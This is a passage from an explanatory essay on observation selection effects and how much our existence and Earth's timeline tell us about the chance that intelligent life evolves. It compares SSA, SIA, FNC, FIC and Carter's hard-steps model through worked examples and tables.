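Schwarz calls the choice of whether to include uninhabited places in the prior somewhat arcane, since any evidence immediately rules them out. But the choice greatly affects what we can infer about p. If the prior covers only inhabited planets, our existence is certain on every hypothesis and can't favour any value of p. If it gives equal weight to all planets, inhabited or not, the chance of being on a planet with intelligence is p, and the ratio is again 10^19. The large-universe formula requires a mixed prior, which includes an uninhabited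 place only when there are no observers at all. Isaacs and colleagues use such a prior, which Schwarz considers entirely implausible.

Brewer and colleagues describe a procedure that would justify the mixed prior. A computer simulates a universe. If observers arise, it picks one at random and reports the details. Otherwise, it reports that there were none. This procedure is coherent, but so is a program that picks a planet at random and reports whether intelligence evolved there. The first program gives the likelihood in the large-universe argument, and the second gives p. We still need a reason to treat our existence as the output of one program rather than the other.

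### Life on Earth as old evidence

Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, tries to avoid the selection effect by assessing the evidence from a time before life began. He disputes Brandon Carter's argument that life on Earth can't show whether abiogenesis is easy or hard. As Whitmire presents it, Carter assigns life on Earth a probability of 1 under both hypotheses because we exist in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

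Whitmire replies that Carter has run into the problem of old evidence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Once scientists know a fact, its probability is 1 under every theory, so Bayes' rule seems to imply that it can't support any of them. But known facts often do support theories. Astronomers had measured an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, and it still counted as evidence for general relativity. The usual remedy is to ask how probable the fact would have been if we hadn't known it. For example, after a coin has landed heads three times, we still judge whether it is fair by using the 1/8 chance that a fair coin had of doing so.

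Whitmire therefore considers how probable life on Earth was before abiogenesis. He argues that Earth was then a typical lifeless Earth-like planet, so whatever we infer about it should apply to the others. He compares two hypotheses: that abiogenesis typically takes much less time than a planet stays habitable, or that it takes much more. He sets aside a third possibility, that the two times are similar, because one depends mainly on chemistry and the other mainly on the Sun, and unrelated timescales seldom coincide. As a check, he finds that only 38 of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides have half-lives within a factor of ten of a year.

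If abiogenesis is fast, the probability of life on Earth is close to 1. If it is slow, Whitmire gives the probability as ε, which he takes to be less than 1/10. With equal priors, the probability that abiogenesis is fast is

1 / (1 + ε) > 1 / 1.1 ≈ 0.91.

This figure comes from where Whitmire draws the line between fast and slow abiogenesis, not from a measurement of chemistry. If abiogenesis happens at a constant rate and takes ten times the habitable period on average, its chance of happening within that period is about 9.5 per cent. If it takes 10^20 times as long, the chance is about 10^−20, and the same calculation makes fast abiogenesis practically certain. The result also depends on the priors. With ε at 1/10, someone who began with odds of 100 to 1 against fast abiogenesis would still think it improbable, at 10 to 1 against. Even if life begins easily, p could be tiny because a later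 step is improbable.

The argument depends most on the choice of Earth as the planet to assess. Calculating probabilities from before abiogenesis deals with the problem of old evidence, but we still have to choose which fact to assess. If abiogenesis is slow, the chance that life would begin on Earth was ε, but the chance that it would begin on at least one planet was still close to 1, provided the universe is large enough. Both probabilities are from before life began, so we can reach Carter's conclusion without treating the evidence as already known.

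Whitmire's coin example doesn't test this step, because the person tossing the coin exists whatever the result. Suppose instead that a thousand rooms each contain a coin, and that the coins are either all fair or all double-headed. An experimenter tosses each coin three times and creates a person in the room only if it lands heads every time. Before the tosses, the chance that a given room would be occupied was 1/8 with fair coins and 1 with double-headed ones. Assuming equal priors, anyone who wakes up and reasons from the chance that their own room would be occupied will think double-headed coins 8 times as probable as fair ones. If they reason from the chance that at least one room would be occupied, the odds stay even, because that chance was practically 1 in both cases. The problem of old evidence doesn't help us choose between these answers.

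Whitmire considers conception a closer parallel. Suppose a couple's chance of conceiving in a year is 85 per cent without contraception and 1 per cent with it. If you initially think it equally likely that your parents did or didn't use contraception, your existence makes it about 99 per cent probable that they didn't. This answer is sensible, but we can also reach it by counting people. If half of all couples use contraception, about 99 per cent of the children conceived in a year have parents who didn't. We can't do the same for abiogenesis, because Whitmire's hypotheses apply to all Earth-like planets at once. If abiogenesis is slow, it was slow on every observer's planet, and likewise if it is fast. He also gives a version in which conception is either easy or hard for everyone, and again gets more than 0.91. That version is a proper parallel, but our everyday judgement about contraception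 no longer supports the answer.

Brewer and colleagues, who don't discuss Whitmire, consider a likelihood proportional to the chance that life begins at a given site, and give equal initial weight to every factor of ten in that chance. Alice, their hypothetical observer, could then be 99.9 per cent sure that the chance is above one in a thousand, even if she had spent her whole life in a jail cell. They think this conclusion is far too strong to draw from her existence alone. It would be reasonable, however, if someone had picked her planet at random and found life there. The example therefore doesn't refute Whitmire, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on treating Earth as a random planet. Earth's lifeless past can't justify treating it that way, since every inhabited planet was once lifeless, however rare such planets are.

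The self-indication assumption (SIA) would justify treating Earth as a random planet, because it also makes the likelihood proportional to the chance of success on each planet. Whitmire mentions SIA only as a possible further reason to favour fast abiogenesis, and notes that it is controversial. If his main argument depends on SIA to treat Earth as a random planet, he can't also use it to raise the prior, because that would count our existence twice.

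## How to count observers

Under SIA, our existence is as informative about p as learning that intelligent life evolved on a randomly chosen planet, whereas under SSA it is almost uninformative. Shulman and Bostrom describe these as the two leading approaches to observation selection effects and consider the dispute between them unsettled. The choice can change the odds on p by many orders of magnitude, so we need to see how each rule works and what else we would have to accept with it.

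### God's Coin Toss

Someone who follows SSA reasons as if she were a random sample from all the actual observers in her reference class, the set of observers among whom she counts herself. Suppose that a hypothesis implies r observers in this class, and that n of them have exactly her evidence. For each hypothesis she calculates

new weight = prior probability × n/r

and then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.

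SIA began as an addition to this rule. It treats your own existence as evidence for hypotheses with many observers, so you first multiply the prior by r. When you then apply SSA, r cancels:

new weight = prior probability × r × n/r = prior probability × n.

"SIA" here means this combination. Neal (2006) points out in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that SIA gives the same answer for any reference class that includes everyone who could have made your observations.

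Shulman and Bostrom use a story to compare the rules. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this but not your room number. Later you learn that your number is 10 or lower. The table gives the probability of heads at each stage, with everyone God creates in the reference class.

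| | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before you learn anything about your number | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| After you learn that it is 10 or lower | 100/101 | 1/2 |

At first, everyone is in your position however the coin landed, so n/r is 1 in both cases and the odds stay even under SSA. Under SIA, you compare the 10 people on heads with the 1,000 on tails, which makes tails 100 times as probable as heads. Once you learn that your number is low, n is 10 in both cases, so the odds become even under SIA. Under SSA, heads becomes 100 times as probable as tails, because those 10 people are the whole reference class on heads but only 1 per cent of it on tails.

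Under both rules, the low number favours heads by 100 to 1. The rules differ on whether waking up at all was already evidence for tails.

### Applying the rules to p

Suppose that there are 10^22 Earth-like planets, that each produces at most one civilisation, and that all civilisations are the same size. We can then count civilisations instead of people. There are about 10^21 of them if p is 0.1 and about 10^12 if p is 10^−10.

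Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* calls the version of SSA whose reference class is planets with civilisations "SSA-civs". You treat Earth as a random sample from those planets, rather than from all planets as on the naive view. Every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, so n/r is 1 for both values of p, and the likelihood ratio is therefore 1. Under SIA, the ratio is 10^21 divided by 10^12, or 10^9.

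The self-indication assumption (SIA) and the naive view give the same ratio when the number of planets, N, is the same on both hypotheses. If p is the probability that a civilisation evolves on a given planet, the expected number of civilisations is Np, so N cancels and leaves the ratio of the two values of p. The two views differ when N is uncertain. The naive view treats our existence like a probe's discovery of a civilisation on a random planet, which provides no evidence about how many planets there are. Under SIA, our existence multiplies the odds of a universe with ten times as many planets, and the same p, by ten.

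Shulman and Bostrom compare a scenario in which intelligence evolves on most planets with life and another in which it evolves on only one in 10^1000 of them. SIA favours the first by a factor of about 10^1000. Even if all other evidence favoured the second by a trillion trillion to one, the odds on the first would still be about 10^976 to 1. They say that a follower of SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

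However, SIA doesn't favour higher values of p without limit. It counts only observers with our evidence, which includes that intelligent life evolved late on Earth and that we see no sign of it elsewhere. If intelligence evolved quickly and almost everywhere, fewer observers might have this evidence. This also affects where the Great Filter is likely to lie.

In an infinite universe, any p above zero gives infinitely many civilisations, so n is infinite on both hypotheses and n/r is one infinity divided by another. Shulman and Bostrom note that SSA and SIA then need a measure over observers, which is a way to assign relative weights to infinite groups. One natural choice is density, where we count the civilisations in a large region and see what the ratio approaches as the region grows. An average region contains 10^9 times as many civilisations if p is 0.1 as if p is 10^−10, so SIA gives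 10^9 again and SSA gives 1. But counting alone doesn't require us to use density, because we could also pair every civilisation in one infinite universe with exactly one in the other and have none left over.

### The case for random sampling

*The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* supports SSA with an example called the Dungeon. A hundred prisoners are in separate cells and know that 90 of the cells are blue on the outside and 10 are red. It seems clear that each prisoner should be 90 per cent confident that their cell is blue. If they all bet on blue, 90 of them will win. So it is reasonable for a prisoner to reason as if they were randomly selected, even though no one assigned the cells by lottery.

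The same reasoning lets scientists learn from observations in a very large universe, where somebody makes each possible observation. Suppose an instrument misleads one observer in a million. If the background radiation is the same in all directions, 999,999 observers in a million find that it is, and if it isn't, only one in a million does. The likelihood ratio is about 1 if scientists use only the fact that somebody got this result, but 999,999 to 1 if they apply SSA.

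These examples don't favour SSA over SIA. In the Dungeon, the number of prisoners is the same whatever the colour of your cell, so SIA also gives 90 per cent. In the second example, the number of observers who get the result is 999,999 times larger if the result is true, so both rules let us trust our instruments. A defender of SSA also has to show that we shouldn't treat our existence as evidence for a large population.

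### The choice of reference class

The main theoretical weakness of SSA is that it doesn't specify the reference class. In God's Coin Toss, suppose the class includes only people who have learned that their number is 10 or lower. Then n/r is 1 on both heads and tails, and your number gives you no evidence about the coin. A class containing only people with exactly your evidence always has this effect, so anyone who used one could never learn which of two theories made her observations more common.

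The conclusion that our existence is little evidence about p depends on leaving organisms such as mice and bacteria out of the reference class. Suppose that life begins on every Earth-like planet, that each planet has about the same number of organisms, and that only the step to intelligence is rare. If the reference class includes every organism, the fraction that are intelligent observers is about 10^9 times larger when p is 0.1 than when it is 10^−10. Finding that you are an intelligent observer would then favour the higher value by a factor of about 10^9, just as under SIA.

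According to Neal, Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, which many people accept is partly subjective. Neal replies that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas the choice of a reference class expresses no factual belief and, if anything, reflects an ethical judgement. He thinks it is unreasonable for such a choice to change anyone's beliefs about facts.

He also shows that people with identical information can disagree if their reference classes differ. Suppose, for example, that two theories are equally probable. There are ten humans under both, but ten aliens under the first and a thousand under the second. Each human shares a room with one alien, and any remaining aliens live alone. A human who includes only humans in her class was certain to have a companion under either theory, so her odds stay even. The alien beside her, who includes only aliens,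 was certain to have a companion under the first theory but had only a 1 per cent chance under the second, so he favours the first by 100 to 1, even after they have discussed everything they know.

If both use a class that includes humans and aliens, they agree on odds of 50.5 to 1 for the first theory. Under SIA, they agree on even odds whichever class they use, because ten humans and ten aliens are in this situation under either theory. Neal concludes that a follower of SSA must include in her class everyone she should expect to agree with. This makes the choice of class less arbitrary but harder to make, since she would have to know what other kinds of observer exist.

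### The Doomsday argument

SSA also leads to an argument that humanity will probably die out early. The philosopher John Leslie developed it and credits Brandon Carter with the idea. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. Suppose that there will be either 200 billion humans in total or 200 trillion, and that ordinary evidence, such as evidence about asteroids and wars, gives the smaller total a probability of only 10 per cent. If you are a random human, the chance of having your birth rank is one in 200 billion if the smaller total is correct and one in 200 trillion if the larger one is. This favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1 and raises its probability to about 99 per cent.

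The Doomsday argument has the same structure as God's Coin Toss after you learn that your room number is low. A birth rank of 60 billion is possible on both hypotheses but is a much smaller fraction of the larger total. If we accept that a low room number makes heads 100 times as probable as tails, it is hard to reject the Doomsday argument without finding a relevant difference between the cases.

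SIA cancels the Doomsday argument. Before you take account of your birth rank, SIA makes the hypothesis with a thousand times as many humans a thousand times as probable. Your birth rank then favours the smaller total by the same factor, leaving the probability at 10 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom cite Ken Olum and Dennis Dieks as writers who developed SIA as a reply to the argument. Neal considers the argument absurd, mainly because its result depends on the choice of reference class. But he warns against adopting a principle just to block it, since the principle might give unacceptable results elsewhere.

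SSA can change the odds you should give a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. Suppose you are the only person who has ever existed, and God will create a million more people if the coin lands tails and none if it lands heads. You are the whole reference class if it lands heads but one of 1,000,001 people if it lands tails, so under SSA you should be almost certain that it will land heads. Under SIA, the odds stay even because exactly one person is in your position either way.

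### The case for SIA

Many everyday cases support the kind of reasoning behind SIA. Shulman imagines a radio show that tosses a coin and calls one random telephone number if it lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails. If you get a call, you should think tails 100 times as probable as heads, because tails made you 100 times as likely to be called. According to SIA, you should treat your existence in the same way. But the show chooses among people who already have telephones, whereas there is no group of people waiting to be chosen to exist. A supporter of SSA can accept the answer about the call and deny that existence works like it.

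The Sleeping Beauty problem avoids this objection by using a single person. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, toss a fair coin and wake her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they put her back to sleep, erase her memory of waking and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. How probable should she think it is that the coin landed heads? If we count awakenings the way SIA counts observers, the answer is 1/3, since only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. SSA gives 1/2 if only her own awakenings are in the reference class.

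Neal considers the arguments for 1/3 conclusive. In one of them, Beauty can take a bet at every awakening that wins her two dollars if the coin landed tails and loses her three if it landed heads. She would refuse if she gave heads a probability of 1/2, since she would expect to lose 50 cents, but accept if she gave it 1/3, since she would expect to gain 33 cents. Over many repetitions, accepting earns her an average of 50 cents per toss, because she wins twice whenever the coin lands tails. However, she could believe that the probability is 1/2 and still accept, on the grounds that her decision will apply twice if the coin landed tails, so the bet shows less clearly what she should believe than what she should do.

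SIA's strongest theoretical advantage is that it doesn't depend on the reference class. We don't have to decide whether to include mice, and the human and the alien in Neal's example agree without first settling on a common class.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA concerns a philosopher who uses it to settle a question in cosmology. In Neal's version, two theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well. One implies that the universe contains about ten trillion intelligent species, and the other implies about ten. The philosopher concludes that the first theory is a trillion times as probable. She would keep believing it after almost any experiment that contradicted it, because the chance of fraud or error in the experiment is far greater than one in a trillion.

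An even more extreme result follows if the universe might be infinite. Suppose someone assigns a probability of one in a billion to there being infinitely many observers like her, and every alternative she considers has only finitely many. Under SIA, the probability of the infinite hypothesis becomes 1, and no finite amount of evidence can then reduce it. Shulman and Bostrom grant that supporters of SIA may accept such results, but suggest that anyone who wants observations to carry more weight should consider alternatives to SIA.

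In *SIA > SSA, part 4*, Carlsmith (2021) defends the presumptuous philosopher. He accepts that her confidence looks bad, but argues that SSA leads to the same kind of confidence. Suppose we know Earth is at the centre of a finite universe, and two theories disagree only about how many people live far from the centre. Under SIA, the odds stay the same, because none of the distant people could be us. Under SSA, we should strongly favour the theory with fewer distant people, because we would be a larger share of the total. A philosopher who follows SSA can then dismiss the cosmologists' experiments. Katja Grace has drawn a similar parallel. The Doomsday argument is another example of this confidence under SSA, and Carlsmith thinks it is worse for SSA to be confident about untossed coins than for SIA to be confident about cosmology.

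This reply shows that rejecting SIA doesn't protect us from extreme conclusions, but it doesn't make SIA's any more plausible. Carlsmith also points out that nobody should be certain which rule is right. Suppose someone gives SIA a probability of 90 per cent and SSA 10 per cent, and initially thinks p = 0.1 and p = 10^−10 equally likely. A simple average of the two rules' answers makes her 95 per cent confident in the higher value, which is a substantial shift but far short of the billion-to-one odds that SIA alone gives.

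Neal thinks that SIA gives the right answer when theories agree about the size of the universe but disagree about how densely intelligent species occur. When they disagree about the size itself, he thinks no clear conclusion is possible. The question about p concerns density, so on his view the famous objection gives us no reason to reject the ratio of 10^9.

We can see why by adapting his example of companions. Suppose that every Earth-like planet has a permanent watcher who exists whether or not intelligence evolves there. A watcher who sees it evolve should favour p = 0.1 over p = 10^−10 by a factor of 10^9, because she would have been there either way. If she tells the humans on her planet everything she knows, they have the same information about evolution as she does, so it would be strange for them to disagree. Even SSA gives about the same ratio if the reference class includes watchers,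 because it then contains observers on planets where intelligence never evolved.

A supporter of SSA can reply that there are no watchers and only actual observers belong in the class. But then discovering silent watchers on barren planets should change our estimate of p by a factor of nearly a billion, even if they tell us nothing about evolution. It is hard to see why their presence should matter so much. This example is awkward for SSA when we are estimating p, whereas the Presumptuous Philosopher is most awkward for SIA when the size of the universe is in dispute.

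### Using every detail of your memory

Neal's own proposal, Full Non-Indexical Conditioning (FNC), uses neither of those rules. Instead, you apply the "somebody has your exact evidence" rule from the comparison with White's view to everything you know, including the name of your kindergarten teacher.

Neal describes an experiment with 1 to 20 subjects, each number initially equally probable. You are one of the subjects. Each subject tosses a fair coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you update only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, the probability of that fact with n subjects is 1 − (7/8)^n. This makes 20 subjects about 7.4 times as probable as one. Neal thinks this is wrong. The sequence shouldn't matter, but your recruitment should make 20 subjects exactly 20 times as probable as one, because you were 20 times as likely to be recruited if there were 20.

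The problem disappears when you include your other memories. Let ε be the tiny probability that a given subject has your age, your hair colour, your taste in music and so on. The chance that some subject has all these traits and gets your sequence is very close to n × ε/8, which is proportional to n. Details that seem irrelevant can therefore replace the word "I", because they make it very unlikely that more than one subject fits the description.

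For the same reason, FNC favours p = 0.1 over p = 10^−10 by a factor of about 10^9 in a universe with 10^22 planets. FNC stops agreeing with SIA when the universe is large enough to contain duplicate observers. Suppose the chance that a given observer has exactly your memories is 10^−300, and count one observer per civilisation. With many more than 10^310 planets, somebody almost certainly has your memories under either value of p, so the ratio falls to 1. In an infinite universe, the ratio is 1 for any two values of p above zero.

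Ordinary scientific evidence then becomes useless too. Neal therefore limits his discussion of these puzzles to universes small enough that they probably contain no duplicates, and he considers infinite universes separately. This restriction is serious if inflation produced a universe much larger than the part we can observe.

### Existing and being selected

Brewer and colleagues develop an alternative that Neal mentions only briefly, called Full Indexical Conditioning, or FIC. It also uses every detail of a person's memory, but it adds that this person is the one whose memories we are using. For Alice, their hypothetical observer, they split the likelihood into two factors:

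P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected, given that she exists).

The first factor is the likelihood in FNC, and the second is the kind of factor that appears in SSA. An observer can be "selected" without anyone making a random draw. In one thought experiment, a professor writes a program to draw conclusions from its user's memories. If the universe contains M observers and the professor can't predict which of them will use the program, each has a probability of 1/M of being the user.

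In their main example, Alice comes from Wales and has spent her whole life in a jail cell. She has read about Wales and the USA but knows nothing about their populations. If each Welsh person has a tiny chance ε of having exactly her characteristics, the chance that she exists is ε times the population of Wales. The chance that she is then the one selected is 1 divided by the combined population. Their product is

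ε × (population of Wales) / (population of Wales + population of the USA),

which is proportional to the Welsh share of the total. If Alice initially considers every share equally probable, the probability that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The total population has dropped out, so her existence provides no direct evidence that there are many people.

Someone from Monaco could reason the same way and become 75 per cent confident that Monaco has more people than the USA. Brewer and colleagues reply that any statistical method sometimes gives misleading answers when the data are unusual, and that few people come from Monaco. They accept the Doomsday argument for similar reasons. Under FIC, the likelihood of a total human population of N is proportional to 1/N if N is at least Alice's birth rank. If she learned that she was the last human alive, the same reasoning would give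 her evidence that few humans had lived before her. They accept this too, but add that she would know so much about the past that the effect would be modest.

### Whether the reference class matters

Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect substantive conclusions if the class is large enough for the question. Suppose that we select Alice from the United Kingdom and North America instead of Wales and the USA. The denominator changes, and the likelihood becomes proportional to the Welsh share of this larger population. But we can write that share as

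(Welsh share of the UK) × (UK share of the whole class).

Alice's evidence therefore still favours a large Welsh share of the UK, in the same proportion as before. The larger class adds a factor that is relevant to a different question. But the method fails if the class is too small. To learn what share of the UK is Welsh, Alice needs a class that includes the whole of the UK. If she includes only herself, the second factor disappears and FIC turns into FNC.

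They then apply FIC to the abundance of life. There are N suitable sites, life begins at each with probability θ, and conscious observers arise where there is life with probability φ, so p is θ × φ. The number of observers cancels between the two factors, as in the large-universe argument, and leaves

ε × (1 − (1 − θφ)^N).

Alice's existence is therefore evidence only against values of θφ below about 1/N. In their example of a million sites, her existence favours p = 0.1 over p = 10^−10 by about 10,000 to 1, because a civilisation would be unlikely to arise anywhere if p were 10^−10. With 10^22 sites, the ratio is 1. They regard this as an advantage over FNC, which they think leads to the same presumptuous confidence as SIA.

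This result depends on a reference class of conscious observers. They expect other choices of class to make little difference, but their own requirement about the size of the class suggests otherwise. To learn what share of the UK is Welsh, Alice must include people from the rest of the UK in her class. Similarly, to learn how often living planets produce intelligence, she should include organisms on living planets that didn't produce it. If the class includes every organism, and each living planet has about the same number, the likelihood becomes proportional to φ. Her existence is then strong evidence for a high chance of intelligence where life has begun, but still provides little evidence about θ.

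Brewer and colleagues could restrict the class to beings who can reason about their memories. But they also write that a reference class need not be connected with consciousness, and that the same method could use data about one rock to learn about rocks in general. If we applied it to Earth as one planet among all Earth-like planets, we would get the naive ratio. Their argument works for Wales because both classes contain actual people. It doesn't settle whether we should count ourselves among civilisations, organisms or planets, and that choice can change the odds on p by a factor of a billion.

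The table compares p = 0.1 with p = 10^−10. Where a rule needs a measure to compare infinite populations, the third column uses density. The last column is for someone who lives in a universe with 10^22 planets and starts with equal confidence in every factor of ten for p between 10^−100 and 1.

| Rule | Ratio with 10^22 planets | Ratio in an infinite universe | Confidence that p is above one in ten |
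|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, class of civilisations | 1 | 1 | 4.5% |
| SSA, class of all organisms, if every planet has life | About 10^9 | About 10^9 | About 90% |
| SIA | 10^9 | 10^9 | 90% |
| FNC | 10^9 | 1 | 90% |
| FIC, class of conscious observers | 1 | 1 | 4.5% |

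## What the lateness of our arrival suggests

Someone who follows SSA and counts only civilisations learns almost nothing about p from the fact that intelligence evolved here. She may learn something from how late it evolved, though, because intelligence needn't have taken most of the available time to evolve in every civilisation's case.

### Carter's three cases

In 1983, Carter compared the age of the Earth, about 5 billion years, with the Sun's total lifetime as an ordinary star, about 10 billion. Mills and colleagues recount that he thought it a strange coincidence that the two figures were within a factor of two of each other. He saw no direct connection between the pace of evolution, which depends on biology, and the lifetime of a star, which depends on physics. He couldn't work out from evolutionary theory how long intelligence takes to evolve on average, so he considered three possibilities.

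If the average time for intelligence to evolve were far shorter than the habitable window, intelligence should have appeared when the Earth was young. Carter could think of no reason for a long delay. For example, if intelligence was equally likely to appear at any moment and took 400 million years on average, the chance of waiting at least 4.4 billion years for it would be e^−11, or about 1 in 60,000.

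The average time might instead be close to the length of the window. This fits the date well, but it requires two unrelated quantities to match. Carter considered such a match much less plausible in advance and would have accepted it only if evidence ruled out the alternatives. Someone who spreads her confidence about the average time evenly over 24 factors of ten gives each only about 4 per cent.

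In the last case, the average time is far longer than the window. Most planets then never produce intelligence, but all observers live on the exceptions, where it appeared before the window closed. It was no more likely to appear early in the window than late, so observers should usually find that a large part of the window has passed. Carter accepted this case because it explains the coincidence, and concluded that intelligence is rare.

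The date itself is strong evidence only against the first case. Suppose that the window is 5.5 billion years and that intelligence depends on a single chance event. In the third case, where the event is extremely improbable, the successes are spread evenly over the window, so 18 per cent of them fall in any given billion years. In the second case, with an average time of 4.4 billion years, about 12 per cent of successes fall in the billion years around our date. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.6, so Carter's preference for the third case over the second rests almost entirely on his view that a coincidence was unlikely in advance. Mills and colleagues also dispute his rejection of the first case, arguing that slow changes in the environment could have delayed us.

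### The hard-steps model

Carter supposed that intelligence requires several hard steps that must happen in order. Let λ be the chance per billion years that a step happens once the previous one is complete, so its average waiting time is 1/λ billion years. The chance that a single step happens by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small.

With two steps, if the first happens at time s, the second has t − s left and a chance of about λ2(t − s). Adding this up over every possible s gives λ1λ2 × t²/2. A third step makes it λ1λ2λ3 × t³/6, and in general

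chance of completing n steps by time t ≈ λ1λ2…λn × t^n / n!

If the window lasts for a time T, we can divide this by the same expression for T to find what share of the successful planets have finished by time t:

(t/T)^n.

The λs have cancelled, so the timing on successful planets doesn't depend on how improbable the steps are. The average time of the last step is T × n/(n + 1), which leaves T/(n + 1) before the window closes.

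The earlier steps are spread evenly over the window for the same reason. Any set of dates in the right order has the same probability density, λ1λ2…λn, so on successful planets the dates are distributed like n darts thrown at random at a line of length T and numbered from left to right. The darts divide the line into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, so step m happens on average at time m × T/(n + 1). On these planets, a step that usually takes a trillion years takes the same time on average as one that usually takes 50 billion.

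The economist Robin Hanson reached the same result in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998). He concluded that the durations of the critical steps are similarly distributed, and that the time remaining until Earth becomes uninhabitable should follow the same distribution. He illustrates this with someone who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The table shows how long each lock usually takes, and how long it takes in the roughly one in 10,000 cases when all five open within the hour.

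| Lock | Usual average | Average when all five open in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 seconds | About 35 seconds |
| 2 | 6 minutes | About 4.5 minutes |
| 3 | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 | 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| Time left over | | 14 minutes |

In the successful attempts, the easy locks take roughly their usual time. The two hardest locks each take the same amount of time, although one is ten times harder, and the time left over is equally long. Someone who saw only these attempts couldn't tell how hard the two hardest locks were.

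These are averages, and individual cases vary widely. With four hard steps in a window of 5.5 billion years, the average gap is 1.1 billion years and the standard deviation is 0.9 billion.

### How many hard steps there were

Suppose that Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left out of 5.5 billion. Setting 5.5/(n + 1) equal to 1.1 gives n = 4, which is also the time taken divided by the time left (4.4/1.1). The dates in the timetable have humans appearing after 69 to 85 per cent of the window, which gives a range of about two to six steps.

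A single arrival date can't determine n precisely. If there were seven hard steps, the average time left would be about 0.7 billion years, but 0.8^7, or 21 per cent, of successes would still come at least as early as ours. The last column of the table gives the likelihood of our date for each n, compared with n = 4.

| Hard steps | Average time left (billion years) | Successes as early as ours | Likelihood |
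|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 80% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 64% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 41% | 1 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 21% | 0.9 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 7% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2 × 10^−10 | 10^−8 |

The lateness of our arrival fits one hard step about as well as twelve, but it practically rules out a hundred. If there were only a few hard steps, it is unlikely that many of them fell within the last few hundred million years, when animals' brains evolved.

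Published estimates of n, the number of hard steps, have changed mainly because estimates of Earth's future have changed. Carter assumed that life could continue until the Sun left its stable phase, so only half the available time had passed. He therefore proposed one or two hard steps, and suggested the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development. Estimates of n rose when climate models reduced the estimated remaining time to about a billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that Watson found a best fit of four steps in 2008, that Carter revised his estimate to five or six that year, and that the geophysicist David Waltham later found that up to 12 were compatible with the evidence at the 95 per cent level.

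The newer climate work reverses part of this change. If plants can survive for another 1.86 billion years, the estimate becomes 4.4/1.86, or about 2.4. In *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, Graham and colleagues infer that there may have been only two or three hard steps, and that intelligence may be easier to evolve than earlier writers concluded. A far longer future would be evidence against hard steps. If Earth's window were 55 billion years instead of 5.5 billion, and there were four hard steps, only about 1 in 24,000 successes would come as early as ours.

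Fewer steps do allow p to be higher. A hard step by definition takes longer than the window on average, so the chance of completing four within the window is at most about 2 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for two. But p has no lower limit. One step with an average wait of 10^20 windows makes p about 10^−20, whereas four steps that each take ten windows on average make it about 4 in a million. As Graham and colleagues acknowledge, intelligence could be extremely rare even with a single hard step. We can use the arrival date to estimate roughly how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were.

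The dates of earlier transitions offer another test, since hard steps should be spread across Earth's history. Mills and colleagues find that the gaps between the five transitions in the timetable average 0.84 billion years, close to the 0.92 billion that the model predicts for five steps in a 5.5-billion-year window. The longest gap is only two or three times the shortest.

The gaps are more regular than random darts would usually produce, which weakens this apparent success for the model. With four or five random gaps, the longest would be no more than three times as long as the shortest at most about one time in ten. Researchers have also proposed using even spacing to identify hard steps, which makes the agreement less impressive. Mills and colleagues reject the model's assumptions but grant that the spacing makes the model more plausible.

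### Estimating the difficulty of each transition

Carter and his successors assumed that certain steps were hard and asked how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues fix the list of transitions and ask how long each takes on average, without assuming that any of them is hard. In their model, each transition becomes possible when the previous one is complete and then has a constant chance per year of happening. β is the average wait for a transition, and t is how long it took on Earth.

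For each average wait, they use a log-uniform prior, which gives equal weight to every factor of ten between 10^−14 billion years, roughly the time a bacterium takes to divide, and 10^10 billion years. A uniform prior on the wait would put nearly all the probability close to the maximum wait, and a uniform prior on the rate would put nearly all of it close to the minimum.

Observers can exist only if all the transitions happened in time. To correct for this, they divide the probability density of the actual dates by F(L), the chance that all n transitions happen within the habitable window L:

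likelihood = (1/β1)e^(−t1/β1) × … × (1/βn)e^(−tn/βn) ÷ F(L).

We can now see what happens when the average waits become extremely long. Each term e^(−t/β) approaches 1, so the part before the division sign approaches 1/(β1β2…βn). According to the hard-steps formula, F(L) approaches L^n/(n! × β1β2…βn). The βs cancel, and the likelihood approaches

n!/L^n.

This limit is a positive constant. Once the transitions are very improbable, making them a trillion times less probable doesn't make the dates any less likely among planets where intelligent life evolves.

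An example shows how little we can then learn from the dates. Suppose that Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago, life appeared 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells 1.8 billion years ago and intelligence today, and that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. The gaps are 0.4, 2.0 and 1.8 billion years, and the habitable period, L, is 5.2 billion years. The table compares possible average waits with these gaps. Both likelihood columns are scaled so that waits equal to the gaps have a value of 1.

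| Average waits | Chance that all three happen in time | Likelihood, corrected for selection | Likelihood, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the gaps | Practically 1 | 10^−9 | 2 × 10^−9 |
| Equal to the gaps | 72% | 1 | 1 |
| Ten times the gaps | 1% | 1.0 | 0.015 |
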